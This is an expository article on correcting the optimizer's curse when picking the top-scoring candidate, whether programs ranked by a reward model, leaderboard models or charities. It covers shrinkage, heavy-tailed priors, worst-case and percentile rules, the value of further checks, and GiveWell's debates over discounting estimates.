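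If quality really is normal and k is at least 0.1, the robust interval is at most 11.4% longer than the usual one. If k is below 0.1, it can be up to 39% longer. For the date function, where k is 0.2, the margin would grow from 8.8 points to at most 9.8, which is half the 19.6-point margin around the raw score.

In best-of-n selection, these intervals may miss the winner's true quality more than 5% of the time, because their 95% coverage is an average over all candidates. They also assume normal scoring errors, so they protect against an unexpected distribution of quality but not against heavy-tailed errors.

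### Which quantity to correct

A programmer may want to know the quality of the chosen candidate (how many dates the installed function will read correctly), the quality of the truly best of the 100 programs, or the regret (how much was lost by installing the wrong one). Berman and colleagues treat these as separate targets. They compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times.

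One of the corrections, *cross-fitting*, uses half of the data to pick a winner and the other half to measure it, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Another uses the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the existing data to estimate how much selection inflates the winner. The methods they recommend for reducing average error are:

| Gap between treatments, in standard deviations of individual outcomes | Quality of the chosen treatment | Quality of the best treatment | Regret |
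|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw averages |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw averages |
| 0.8 | Raw averages | Raw averages | Raw averages |

Cross-fitting gives an unbiased forecast but is a poor way to choose, because each choice uses only half the data. If two treatments differ by 0.5 and each has 50 participants, the chance of choosing the worse one is 0.6% with all the data and 3.9% with half. A company can avoid this loss by choosing with all the data and using the correction only for its forecast.

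The best method also depends on how the company measures accuracy. When Berman and colleagues matched their simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting had the least bias for the chosen treatment, but empirical Bayes had the smallest mean squared error. Cross-fitting's estimates are right on average but vary more from one experiment to the next.

Raw averages are best for choosing treatments in these simulations because the treatments have errors of similar size. Moon studies policies whose estimates differ greatly in precision, and shows that using empirical Bayes can lead to nearly the best possible decisions when using raw estimates does not.

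*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for the prompt with the highest score on a set of test questions. A developer who will run such a search again needs to know how well the prompts it chooses perform on average, and the score of one past winner doesn't measure that. Zhang and colleagues freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure performance. In tests with eleven language models, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

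### Correcting a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues estimate the quality of the language model that tops a leaderboard without using a prior. From a benchmark with N tasks, they draw m tasks at random with replacement and rank the models on those. They record how far the winner's score on the m tasks exceeds its score on all N. After thousands of draws, they average these differences and multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on the full benchmark have smaller errors than scores on the samples.

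For SWE-bench Verified, N is 500 and m is 268. Drawing all 500 would work poorly when the top models are nearly tied, because a model that was lucky on the real benchmark would start every draw with a lead about as large as the new errors and would win too often. Smaller samples have larger errors, so that lead matters less.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured the winner on the other half. The average gap between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

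In simulations where each model's true ability was known, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The root-mean-square error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55, because the method corrects for the average effect of luck but not for how lucky a particular winner was.

A corrected score also doesn't establish which model is best. The two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-ranked model did in 26.4%. The method placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order the benchmark cannot reliably determine.

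This correction doesn't require knowing the error's tail, because one task can change a model's score by at most 0.2 points out of 100. It corrects only for the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues warn that scores can also be too high because a model saw the tasks in training or because developers reported only their best results.

### Signs of a bad fit

Mudd and colleagues recommend checking a fitted model by simulating new data from it. If the real scores look unusual next to the simulated ones, the model is probably wrong. But even if a model reproduces the scores perfectly, its estimates of quality can still include scoring error, so the programmer also needs to compare past winners' posterior means with their later results.

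Suppose 50 past date functions had an average posterior mean of 67%, but read only 64% of dates correctly in use. The normal model gives each function's quality a standard deviation of 4.5 points around its posterior mean, so if the qualities are independent, the average of 50 should be within about 1.3 points of the forecast. A shortfall of 3 points is strong evidence that the discounts are too small, and the scoring error may be larger or have a heavier tail than the model assumes. If winners do better than forecast, as they did at Meta with the single factor, the discounts are too large, perhaps because quality has a heavy tail.

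The programmer should make this comparison separately for moderate and extreme scores, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the wild-error example, a shrinkage factor of one-third undervalues a score of 2 and greatly overvalues a score of 6, so in a batch with the right mix of scores, the average result would match the average forecast almost exactly.

Even a model that passes these checks may not apply to new candidates. Eurus-7B was good at selecting among one language model's programs but bad at selecting among another's, so a record from the first would have given the wrong discount for the second. The record may also contain too few cases with scores as high as the new winner's, especially if only a random sample of it has gold labels.

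## Setting the discount when the data cannot settle the tail

A programmer with few gold labels for high scorers still has to decide how much to discount a score of 6. The discounted score is 0.34 if extreme scores come from very large scoring errors and 5.66 if they come from exceptional programs. To average the two, the programmer needs a probability for each case. Other rules don't require the programmer to state these probabilities, but most of them assume some implicitly.

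### The tail as one more unknown

Let *a* be the probability that the rare extremes lie in quality and not in error. Both versions of the running example predict the same distribution of scores, so seeing a score doesn't change a, and

posterior mean = a × (estimate if programs are exceptional) + (1 − a) × (estimate if errors are wild).

At a score of 6 this gives 3.00 for a = 0.5, 1.40 for a = 0.2 and 0.87 for a = 0.1. For a = 0.2, the two terms at higher and lower scores are as follows (sums can differ by 0.01 because of rounding):

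| Score | 0.2 × estimate with exceptional programs | 0.8 × estimate with wild errors | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 0.06 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.08 | 2.06 |

The posterior mean dips because the wild-error term falls sharply between scores of 5 and 6, faster than the other term grows. Above a score of about 7, the wild-error term has almost no further to fall, and the posterior mean rises again by about 0.2 per point. A program has to score about 9.3 to have the same posterior mean as one that scores 4. The dip disappears if a is above about 0.37.

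For very high scores, the shrinkage factor approaches a, so with a = 0.2 a program keeps about a fifth of its score. In the normal model, the programmer could estimate the shrinkage factor from the variances of the scores and the error. Here, single scores, however many, give no information about it. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) splits a prior into an "updatable" part, which concerns the distribution of the data, and a part that the data cannot revise because it concerns what underlies that distribution. a belongs to the second part.

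The formula is linear in a, so only the average value of a matters for a single choice. A programmer who thinks all values of a from 0 to 0.4 are equally likely gets the same posterior mean as one who is certain it is 0.2.

When the scores don't settle the value of *a*, knowledge of the subject can narrow it down. A function that reads dates cannot get more than 100% of them right. If its score is far above what a perfect function would normally get, most of the excess must be error, so *a* should be near zero. Research ideas have no such ceiling, and a few are worth many times the average, which justifies a higher *a*.

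### What the standard priors assume

Statisticians who want robust estimates usually set a indirectly, by giving a heavy tail to either the error or quality. The table shows a program's expected quality under several common choices. Every distribution is centered at 0 with a scale of 1, and the Student-t has 3 degrees of freedom.

| Quality | Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
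| Normal | Normal | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Normal | Student-t | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Student-t | Normal | 1.17 | 3.03 | 5.30 | 9.59 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 1.28 | 3.44 | 5.65 | 9.80 |
| Horseshoe | Normal | 1.06 | 3.45 | 5.66 | 9.80 |
| Student-t | Student-t | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

**Student-t errors.** If quality is normally distributed, Student-t errors amount to a = 0, and an extreme score is worth almost nothing. One argument for assuming Student-t errors is that nobody knows the error variance exactly. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) shows that if a normal variable's precision (one divided by its variance) is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution with shape α, the variable follows a Student-t with 2α degrees of freedom. A programmer who knows the error variance only from ten labeled programs should therefore use roughly 10 degrees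 of freedom, even if every error is normal.

The degrees of freedom are hard to estimate. Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, compared four estimators on simulated data. When the true value was 2, all four were typically off by about 0.35 with 300 observations and one coefficient to fit. For true values of 5 and 10, they used 2,500 and 4,500 observations because smaller samples caused numerical trouble. With 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the optimization failed in about two-thirds of runs. For a reward model, each observation would be a program with a gold label.

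With fewer labels, the discount depends mostly on the prior for the degrees of freedom. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) treats the normal distribution (infinite degrees of freedom) as the default and proposes a prior that favors it unless the data show otherwise. It warns that many common priors rule out the normal case and overfit when the errors are normal. For best-of-n, though, a prior that favors normal errors is less cautious, because it discounts high scores less.

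Even a small chance of a heavy tail can dominate the estimate of quality when the score is high. Suppose quality is normal, and the programmer gives a 90% chance to normal errors and a 10% chance to Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom. A single program that scores 6 raises the chance of Student-t errors to about 90%, and its expected quality is 0.93. This increase depends on the assumption that quality is normal, which leaves the error as the only possible source of a heavy tail, so the score alone is not enough to establish the tail of the error.

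With normal errors, Student-t and Cauchy priors on quality amount to a = 1. The Cauchy distribution is a Student-t with 1 degree of freedom, and its tail is so heavy that it has no mean. Under a Cauchy prior, a program's score of 10 is discounted to 9.80. Mudd and colleagues chose the settings of their hybrid shrinkage to imply a Cauchy prior, so their method discounts extreme scores in much the same way.

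**The horseshoe prior.** This prior is meant for cases where most candidates are close to average and a few are far from it. Each candidate's quality is normal with its own standard deviation λ, which is drawn from the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. If the error variance is 1, the candidate's shrinkage factor is λ²/(λ² + 1). Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, review its properties. Before any score is seen, the shrinkage factor k has a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose density is U-shaped like a horseshoe. About 41% of the probability lies below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a large minority of candidates are either shrunk almost to the average or left almost alone. After a score of s, the density of k is proportional to

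exp(ks²/2) / √k,

so a high score pushes k toward 1. At a score of 1, the horseshoe's estimate is 0.38, compared with 0.55 under the Cauchy prior. At a score of 6 the two differ by only 0.01.

This treatment of high scores, which statisticians often list as a strength, can do harm when the data contain little information about a quantity. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017) points out this problem and adds a limit, so that even the largest values are shrunk at least as much as under a normal prior with variance c². With c = 2 and an error variance of 1, an extreme score keeps 80% of its value. The horseshoe can also shrink large signals too much. *Tail-adaptive Bayesian shrinkage* (2020) applied it to prostate cancer data and found that it preserved large signals when the analysis covered 50 genes but pulled them strongly toward zero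 when it covered more.

When quality and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, symmetry makes the expected quality exactly half the score, as in the normal model, but the programmer's uncertainty is very different. After a score of 10, the normal model puts the quality close to 5. If both follow Student-t distributions, a quality of 5 is about six times less likely than 0 or 10.

The scales now determine a. If quality has scale τ, error has scale σ and both have 3 degrees of freedom, the shrinkage factor for very high scores approaches

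a = τ³ / (τ³ + σ³).

Equal scales give *a* = 0.50, and doubling the scale of quality gives *a* = 0.89. A programmer who picks these scales to fit the middle of the distribution also sets *a* without noticing. If the degrees of freedom differ, *a* goes to 0 or 1.

Robust regression also combines Student-t errors with horseshoe-type priors, and the combination works well there. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) proves that moving one observation toward infinity has only a limited effect on the estimates, because the weight on that observation falls to zero. Under normal errors, the effect grows without limit. But in a regression, an outlier can be identified by comparing it with other observations that depend on the same coefficients, and a program with a single score has no other observations for that comparison.

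### Four rules for five programs

Suppose the programmer has five programs, which score 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and believes that a is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, with 0.2 as the best guess. Four rules give these values:

| Score | Average, a = 0.2 | Range, a from 0.1 to 0.5 | Worst case in that range | 10th percentile of quality, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.90 to 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.91 |
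| 5 | 1.92 | 1.73 to 2.50 | 1.73 | −0.42 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 0.87 to 3.00 | 0.87 | −1.02 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 0.86 to 4.00 | 0.86 | −1.07 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 1.08 to 5.00 | 1.08 | −1.05 |

The program that scores 10 ranks higher by the average, but the one that scores 4 ranks higher by both the worst case and the percentile. Using the range leaves the choice between them open.

If a is right, no other rule based on the same scores gives better programs on average than averaging over the models, by the same argument that supports choosing by posterior mean. Acting only on the most likely model, wild errors, does worse because it values a score of 6 at 0.34 and ignores a one-in-five chance of a program worth 5.66. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, tested a similar shortcut in simulated interest-rate decisions. A rule that treated point estimates as the truth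 had a median expected regret almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule when the rate changes were surprises, and three times when the central bank announced them in advance.

The main objection is that the programmer made up the value of a. The choice between the programs that score 4 and 10 flips at a = 0.19, and nobody can justify choosing 0.20 over 0.18. Collecting more scores will never correct a bad guess.

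**Reporting a range.** A range shows how much the answer depends on the assumption. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) notes that averaging over a quantity the data cannot determine is a form of Bayesian model averaging, and it mentions a recommendation by Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide to report the possible values alongside the average. The paper itself studies the point at which a conclusion breaks down, which is often the most useful number to report. For example, if a report states that the program that scores 10 is better if a exceeds 0.19, people can use what they know of the task to argue about whether it does.

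A range doesn't help a programmer who has to install a single discount. Its endpoints are also guesses. If *a* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range for a score of 10 runs from 0.10 to 9.90.

**The worst case over a set of priors.** Under the *gamma-minimax* rule, the chooser finds, for each option, the prior in a set that makes it look worst, then takes the option whose worst case is best. Herbert Robbins proposed the rule in 1951, and its name comes from the letter Γ, which stands for the set of priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places it between two older rules. It is the same as ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains a single prior, and when the set contains every possible prior it is the same as minimax, which guards against the least favorable outcome, however unlikely.

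The worst-case rule appeals to people who distrust any single value of a, and it protects them if the low end of the range is right. Critics usually complain that it ignores good options. In the table, choosing the program that scores 4 gives up 3.00 units of expected quality if a is 0.5, while choosing the one that scores 10 gives up only 0.82 if a is 0.1. The rule does not take this difference into account. If the set included a = 0, the rule would value a score of 10, or even 100, at about a hundredth of its face value. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier papers which found that minimizing the worst loss gives trivial recommendations when a policymaker chooses between a new treatment and the old one.

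Defenders of the worst-case rule reply that the average only looks better because it relies on an invented a. This is a fair objection to a particular value of a, but it also applies to their rule. For every program with a high score, the worst case over the range 0.1 to 0.5 is the average with a = 0.1, and the programmer invented that endpoint too, choosing it because it was low.

A common fix is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the program that would be best for the true a. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, develop both versions for choices where the data only partly determine the payoffs. The program that scores 10 is then the better choice, since its largest regret is 0.82, compared with 3.00 for the one that scores 4. Choosing at random, with a 79% chance of the program that scores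 10 and a 21% chance of the other, lowers the largest expected regret to 0.64. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues likewise find that the best rule often has to randomize. However, many users would dislike choosing a program by lottery, and the limits of 0.1 and 0.5 still determine the result.

Worst-case rules also have a consistency problem. The chooser can find the worst prior once, for a whole plan of what to do after each possible result, or separately after each result. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows how the second method can go wrong. A policy's effect in a study was either −2 or +2, with equal probability, and its effect elsewhere is within 1 unit of that. Every prior in the set puts the average effect elsewhere at 0, so the worst case before the study reports is also 0. The study, which is perfectly accurate, then reports its result. The worst case becomes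 −3 if the result is −2 and +1 if it is +2, which averages to −1. No single prior in the set can produce both of these worst cases, because its average effect would then be −1 instead of 0.

Likewise, the worst case uses a = 0.1 for a program that scores 6 and a = 0.5 for one that scores −6, though a has a single value for a given reward model and kind of program. Lim treats the whole-plan version as the benchmark and recommends the other only when the set of priors has a particular structure, for example when the chooser has no view about the part that data cannot resolve.

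**A fixed lower percentile.** The programmer can instead use the quality that a program has a 90% chance of exceeding. This 10th percentile depends little on the exact value of a. For a score of 10, it is −1.05 with a = 0.2 and −0.74 with a = 0.5. The rule is also natural when a program below some standard would do serious damage and any program above it is good enough. A similar rule has been disputed at GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

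But the percentile doesn't reflect how good the program might be. With a = 0.2, a program that scores 10 gets about the same value as one that scores 6, and both rank below one that scores 2, whose 10th percentile is 0.09. The ranking would be the same even if the exceptional programs were worth a thousand. The value can also jump, because once a passes about 0.9, the low-quality outcome no longer fills the bottom tenth of the distribution. At a = 0.95, a score of 10 gets a value of 8.3. The choice of percentile is also as arbitrary as the choice of a.

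If the programmer makes many such choices and can tolerate the failures, averaging is the best of the four options, and the breakdown value of *a* should be reported with the answer. The case for using a percentile or the worst case is stronger when a single bad program could do lasting harm.

### Checking the finalist

The programmer can often do better than argue about a, by checking the leading program again. Decision analysts measure what a check is worth by the *expected value of sample information*, which *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from having the new data. For best-of-n selection, this is

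value of a check = average of (highest posterior mean after the check) − (highest posterior mean now).

A check that cannot change the choice is worth nothing, even if the programmer learns a lot from it.

Suppose two finalists score 6 and 4, and a is 0.2. The posterior means are 1.40 and 1.92, so without more information the programmer installs the program that scores 4. Four kinds of information would raise the expected quality of the installed program by these amounts:

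| Information | Gain in expected quality |
|---|---|
| A finer prior: a is 0.1 or 0.3, each equally likely | 0 |
| Certainty about whether quality or error has the heavy tail | 0.71 |
| One more score for the program that scores 6, with an independent error | 0.75 |
| A gold label for the program that scores 6 | 0.80 |

The finer prior has no value here because the program that scores 4 is better at both values of a, though only barely at 0.3. A second score is worth slightly more than complete knowledge of the tail because it usually shows whether this program's error was wild, not just that errors sometimes are.

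A more precise prior helps when a is near the value at which the choice of finalist changes. With finalists that score 10 and 4, learning whether a is 0.1 or 0.3 raises expected quality by 0.41, but getting a second independent score for the program that scored 10 raises it by about 1.4.

Checking a finalist also refines the prior a for later tasks, as long as the programmer keeps the result. If the program that scored 6 scores 6 again, a rises from 0.2 to 0.97, and if it scores 0, a falls to about 0.002.

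All of this assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If a wild error has a 50% chance of recurring in the second score, a second high score leaves the program's expected quality at about 2, barely above the alternative, so the check is worth very little. When the only available check is another run of the same reward model, the programmer gains more from thinking harder about *a*.

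How much to sample also depends on what each sample costs. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, criticize fixing either a budget or an error rate in advance. They propose minimizing the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice, with both in the same unit, usually money. In their running example, one option is worth exactly 0. The other's true value is uncertain, with a normal prior of mean 0, and samples of it have a standard deviation of 100,000, which is √5 times the prior's. The best fixed number of samples is about 207 if each costs 1 and about 18 if each costs 100.

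Better information can save far more than a cleverer use of the same estimates. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) assigned 150 software management tasks to language models, counting both the cost of each attempt and the payout lost when a model failed. Using the best single model for every task cost $71,625. Choosing a model for each task from estimated success rates saved only about $1,000, while choosing with knowledge of how each model would actually do lowered the cost to $35,625. No real check is that good, so the achievable saving would be smaller.

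When there are several finalists, the checks should be ones that could change the winner. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) ranks possible checks by multiplying three factors and dividing by the resources each check requires. The factors are whether the result could change the decision about a candidate, how uncertain the result is, and how close the candidate is to being selected. The last step is to compare the top two candidates directly, in both orders.

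Some checks apply to many candidates at once. If half of the date functions read 03/04 as 3 April and the other half read it as 4 March, finding out which format the data use eliminates half of the pool. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which 64 candidates represent every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions. Checking all six questions identifies the right candidate, whereas testing whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success. A shared check is useless if all the leading candidates agree on the point, since the result shifts their scores together. No check helps when the pool contains no good candidate. In the paper's tests on medical images, with 16 candidate answers per question, between 18% and 39% of the questions had no correct answer in the pool.

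## How charity evaluators discount their estimates

Charity evaluators often have to set a discount when they can't check the finalist. Treating children for parasitic worms may raise their incomes as adults, but finding out takes decades, and for most programs nobody measures the result. GiveWell and its critics have argued since 2011 about how to discount estimates when gold labels are this hard to get.

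### Karnofsky's case for a prior

Some donors multiply a few rough guesses together, treat the result as the expected good per dollar, and give to the charity with the highest figure. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized this method in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), arguing that a donor should combine each estimate with a prior, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

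Karnofsky's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with v reviews has a shrinkage factor of v/(v + 10). A beer with three five-star reviews gets a rating of 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. Nobody has justified the number ten. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically.

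A donor has a harder problem, because nobody knows the average quality of charities or which group to average over. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others. Karnofsky therefore doubted that donors could usually make the adjustment by formula. He preferred to rely on intuition, state it openly and let others criticize it.

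He also objected to cutting estimates by a fixed percentage. The size of such a cut doesn't depend on how large the error in the estimate might be, or on how far the estimate lies from what health programs usually achieve. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, had used a cut of this kind to defend the charity Deworm the World. The published estimate for deworming was $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch argued that even if the charity wasted the 26% of its money that didn't go to deworming programs, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent.

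Karnofsky's extreme case is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Suppose the donor's prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The stranger's claim implies a value of X for paying, but it is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The normal shrinkage factor is then 1/(1 + X²), so

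expected value = X/(1 + X²).

If a donor discounts every claim by the same proportion, a large enough claim will still come out ahead, even when the discount seems cautious. For example, assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless leaves 0.01 at X = 100, about the same as the formula. At X = 1,000,000, it leaves 100, while the formula leaves one millionth.

### Errors that grow with the estimate

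Karnofsky applied the same formula to ordinary charities in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011). The discounted value peaks at 0.5, when the rough estimate X is 1, and then falls as X grows. A charity with a rough estimate of 10 has a discounted value of 0.10.

This reversal depends on how fast the error grows. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord of Giving What We Can doubted that it grows in proportion to the estimate and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. The discounted values under each assumption are:

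| Estimate X | Error SD always 1 | Error SD √X | Error SD X/2 | Error SD X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With √X, the value levels off at 1 and never falls. It falls eventually if the error grows any faster than that.

Karnofsky chose proportional growth because it keeps the chance that the charity is really average or worse at 16%, whatever the estimate. He thought this was realistic for back-of-the-envelope calculations, because if he calculated that bed nets saved lives for $0.0001 each, he would suspect a mistake. Another commenter, Ron Noble, found the model counterintuitive because it implies that the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be the worst ever. Karnofsky answered that this happens with normal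 distributions but not with log-normal ones.

The formula can be used to judge an estimate that the donor has already seen, but it can't describe how the errors arise. For a charity of any given quality, the density of an estimate X would fall only like 1/X, so the total probability would be infinite. Karnofsky was in effect assuming a heavier error tail than any real distribution has, so it isn't surprising that his formula gives extreme estimates almost no weight.

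More evidence raises the peak. If K independent estimates all equal X, and each has an error standard deviation of X, the discounted value is

X/(1 + X²/K),

which peaks at √K/2 when X is √K. Four estimates double the maximum to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more from finding new kinds of evidence than from finding a charity with a higher estimate.

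He also warned that formal estimates of the same charity are far from independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, adding estimates cannot raise the maximum above 0.71. GiveWell therefore looked at charities from different angles and searched for claims that might not match reality.

### The log-normal version

Charities' effects probably differ by multiples, which suits a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normal. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei to write up the mathematics. In his version, the estimate is the true effect multiplied by an error factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the normal formula applies to the logarithms. If the median charity has an effect of 1, then

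discounted estimate = (raw estimate)^k,

where k is the usual shrinkage factor, calculated from the variances of the logarithms.

Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and the error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Then k is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A charity that looks 100 times as good as the median is worth 100^0.2 = 2.5 times the median, and one that looks 10 times as good is worth 1.6 times the median. The tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of 1.6, so solid evidence that the second charity is twice as good in some other respect would reverse the ranking. Amodei drew the same conclusion.

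These discounted figures are medians. The remaining uncertainty is skewed upward, so the expected effect is higher, about 4.3 for the first charity. A donor who wants to save the most lives on average should use the expected effect.

The difference matters for Karnofsky's falling curve, which he thought was trivial to adapt to log-normal distributions. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and an estimate of 10^X has an error of X orders of magnitude. The median effect then peaks at about 3.2, when the estimate is 10. The expected effect also peaks and then falls, but the reversal is much milder. It peaks at about 22, when the estimate is about 470, and for larger estimates it falls only toward 14, the average for all charities.

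### How heavy is the tail of charity quality?

Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's second post, objected that a normal prior rules out very effective charities. Under such a prior, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile would lie 128 standard deviations above the mean, and no evidence could make that believable. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich countries.

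Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from the prior. If humanity survives for a very long time, then some past projects, such as the search for dangerous asteroids, which cost a few million dollars a year, did immense good. The prior rules out such immensely effective projects, so a donor who believed it could conclude, without investigating, that humanity will soon die out or stagnate. Ord thought that even a log-normal prior had too thin an upper tail, citing the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution in farming. He added that it gives no probability to projects that do harm.

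Karnofsky accepted the objection to a literal normal prior but considered a log-normal one defensible. He also guessed that his broad conclusions hold for any prior under which the chance of an impact above X falls faster than X rises. He was right for the model in which the error's standard deviation equals the estimate X. When X is huge, every ordinary level of quality is almost equally likely to produce that estimate, so expected quality returns to the prior mean, as long as that mean is finite. A heavy-tailed prior therefore doesn't make extreme estimates credible if the error grows with them.

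Extreme claims are discounted much less when the error has a fixed size in orders of magnitude. In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) compared log-normal and Pareto priors for four causes under this assumption. Each prior has a median of 1, the estimated value of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. In the table, σ is the log-normal prior's standard deviation in orders of magnitude, and α is the Pareto exponent. A lower α means a heavier tail.

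| Cause | Raw estimate | Error (orders of magnitude) | Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | Log-normal, σ = 1 | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Malaria nets | 11 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Campaigns for farm animals | 20,000 | 0.8 | 16 | 419 | 34 | 2,667 |
| AI safety | 10^40 | 2.0 | 225 | 10^8 | 9 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^34 |

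For malaria nets, the choice of prior changes the answer by less than a factor of two. For AI safety, it changes it by a factor of 10^32. (Dickens's log-normal figures are medians and his Pareto figures are means, but this makes little difference on such a scale.)

Whether a fixed percentage cut is reasonable depends on the tail of the prior. Under a Pareto prior, all large enough estimates are cut by the same fraction, which depends on α and the size of the error. Karnofsky had criticized this kind of cut. Under a log-normal prior, the fraction grows with the estimate.

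Dickens found little data on that tail. Published cost-effectiveness estimates for health programs looked roughly log-normal, but they were few, possibly inaccurate and not a random sample. He chose the log-normal prior with σ = 0.5, largely because its results seemed reasonable. The Pareto prior with α = 3 implied that $1 for AI safety was worth about $94 quadrillion in cash transfers, which he didn't believe. He acknowledged that choosing a prior by its results is partly circular.

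Shulman replied that a fixed prior can't respond to evidence that its shape is wrong, and proposed mixing several priors. Suppose a donor gives a 90% chance to the log-normal prior with σ = 0.5 and 10% to the Pareto prior with α = 3. The estimate of 10^40 raises the chance of the Pareto prior above 99.9%, and the donor gets almost exactly the Pareto answer. Like the results for the mixtures in the previous section, this result depends on assuming that the other distribution, here the error, has a light tail. An average cause would need an error of 20 standard deviations to reach 10^40. If analysts occasionally make errors that large, perhaps because the whole model is mistaken, the enormous values in the last row disappear.

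Dickens also considered using a different prior for each cause, such as one with a median of 10 for factory-farmed animals, because donors neglect them. Shulman objected that this exempts one kind of evidence from the discount. With σ = 0.5 and the error Dickens gives for animal campaigns, raising the estimate tenfold multiplies the discounted value by 1.9, while raising the prior median tenfold multiplies it by 5.2. The choice of category for a cause can therefore affect the result more than the evidence about the cause itself.

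### Haber's 20th percentile

Noah Haber, one of the winners of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse because it ranked programs by single best guesses. Haber proposed giving each important input a probability distribution, simulating the resulting cost-effectiveness many times, and ranking programs by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that this would discount the programs twice, because its analysts had already lowered the doubtful inputs.

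In the normal model, suppose quality and error both have variance 1 and a program's raw estimate is 3. The posterior mean of its quality is then 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so a donor who shrinks the estimate and then takes the 20th percentile gets 0.90, well below the expected value of 1.5. GiveWell's complaint is justified in this case if the goal is to do the most good on average.

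But a donor who takes the 20th percentile of the raw estimate, with no shrinkage, gets 2.16, which is too high. This method always subtracts 0.84 error standard deviations, whereas the correct discount grows with the estimate. In this example, the two discounts are equal only at an estimate of 1.68.

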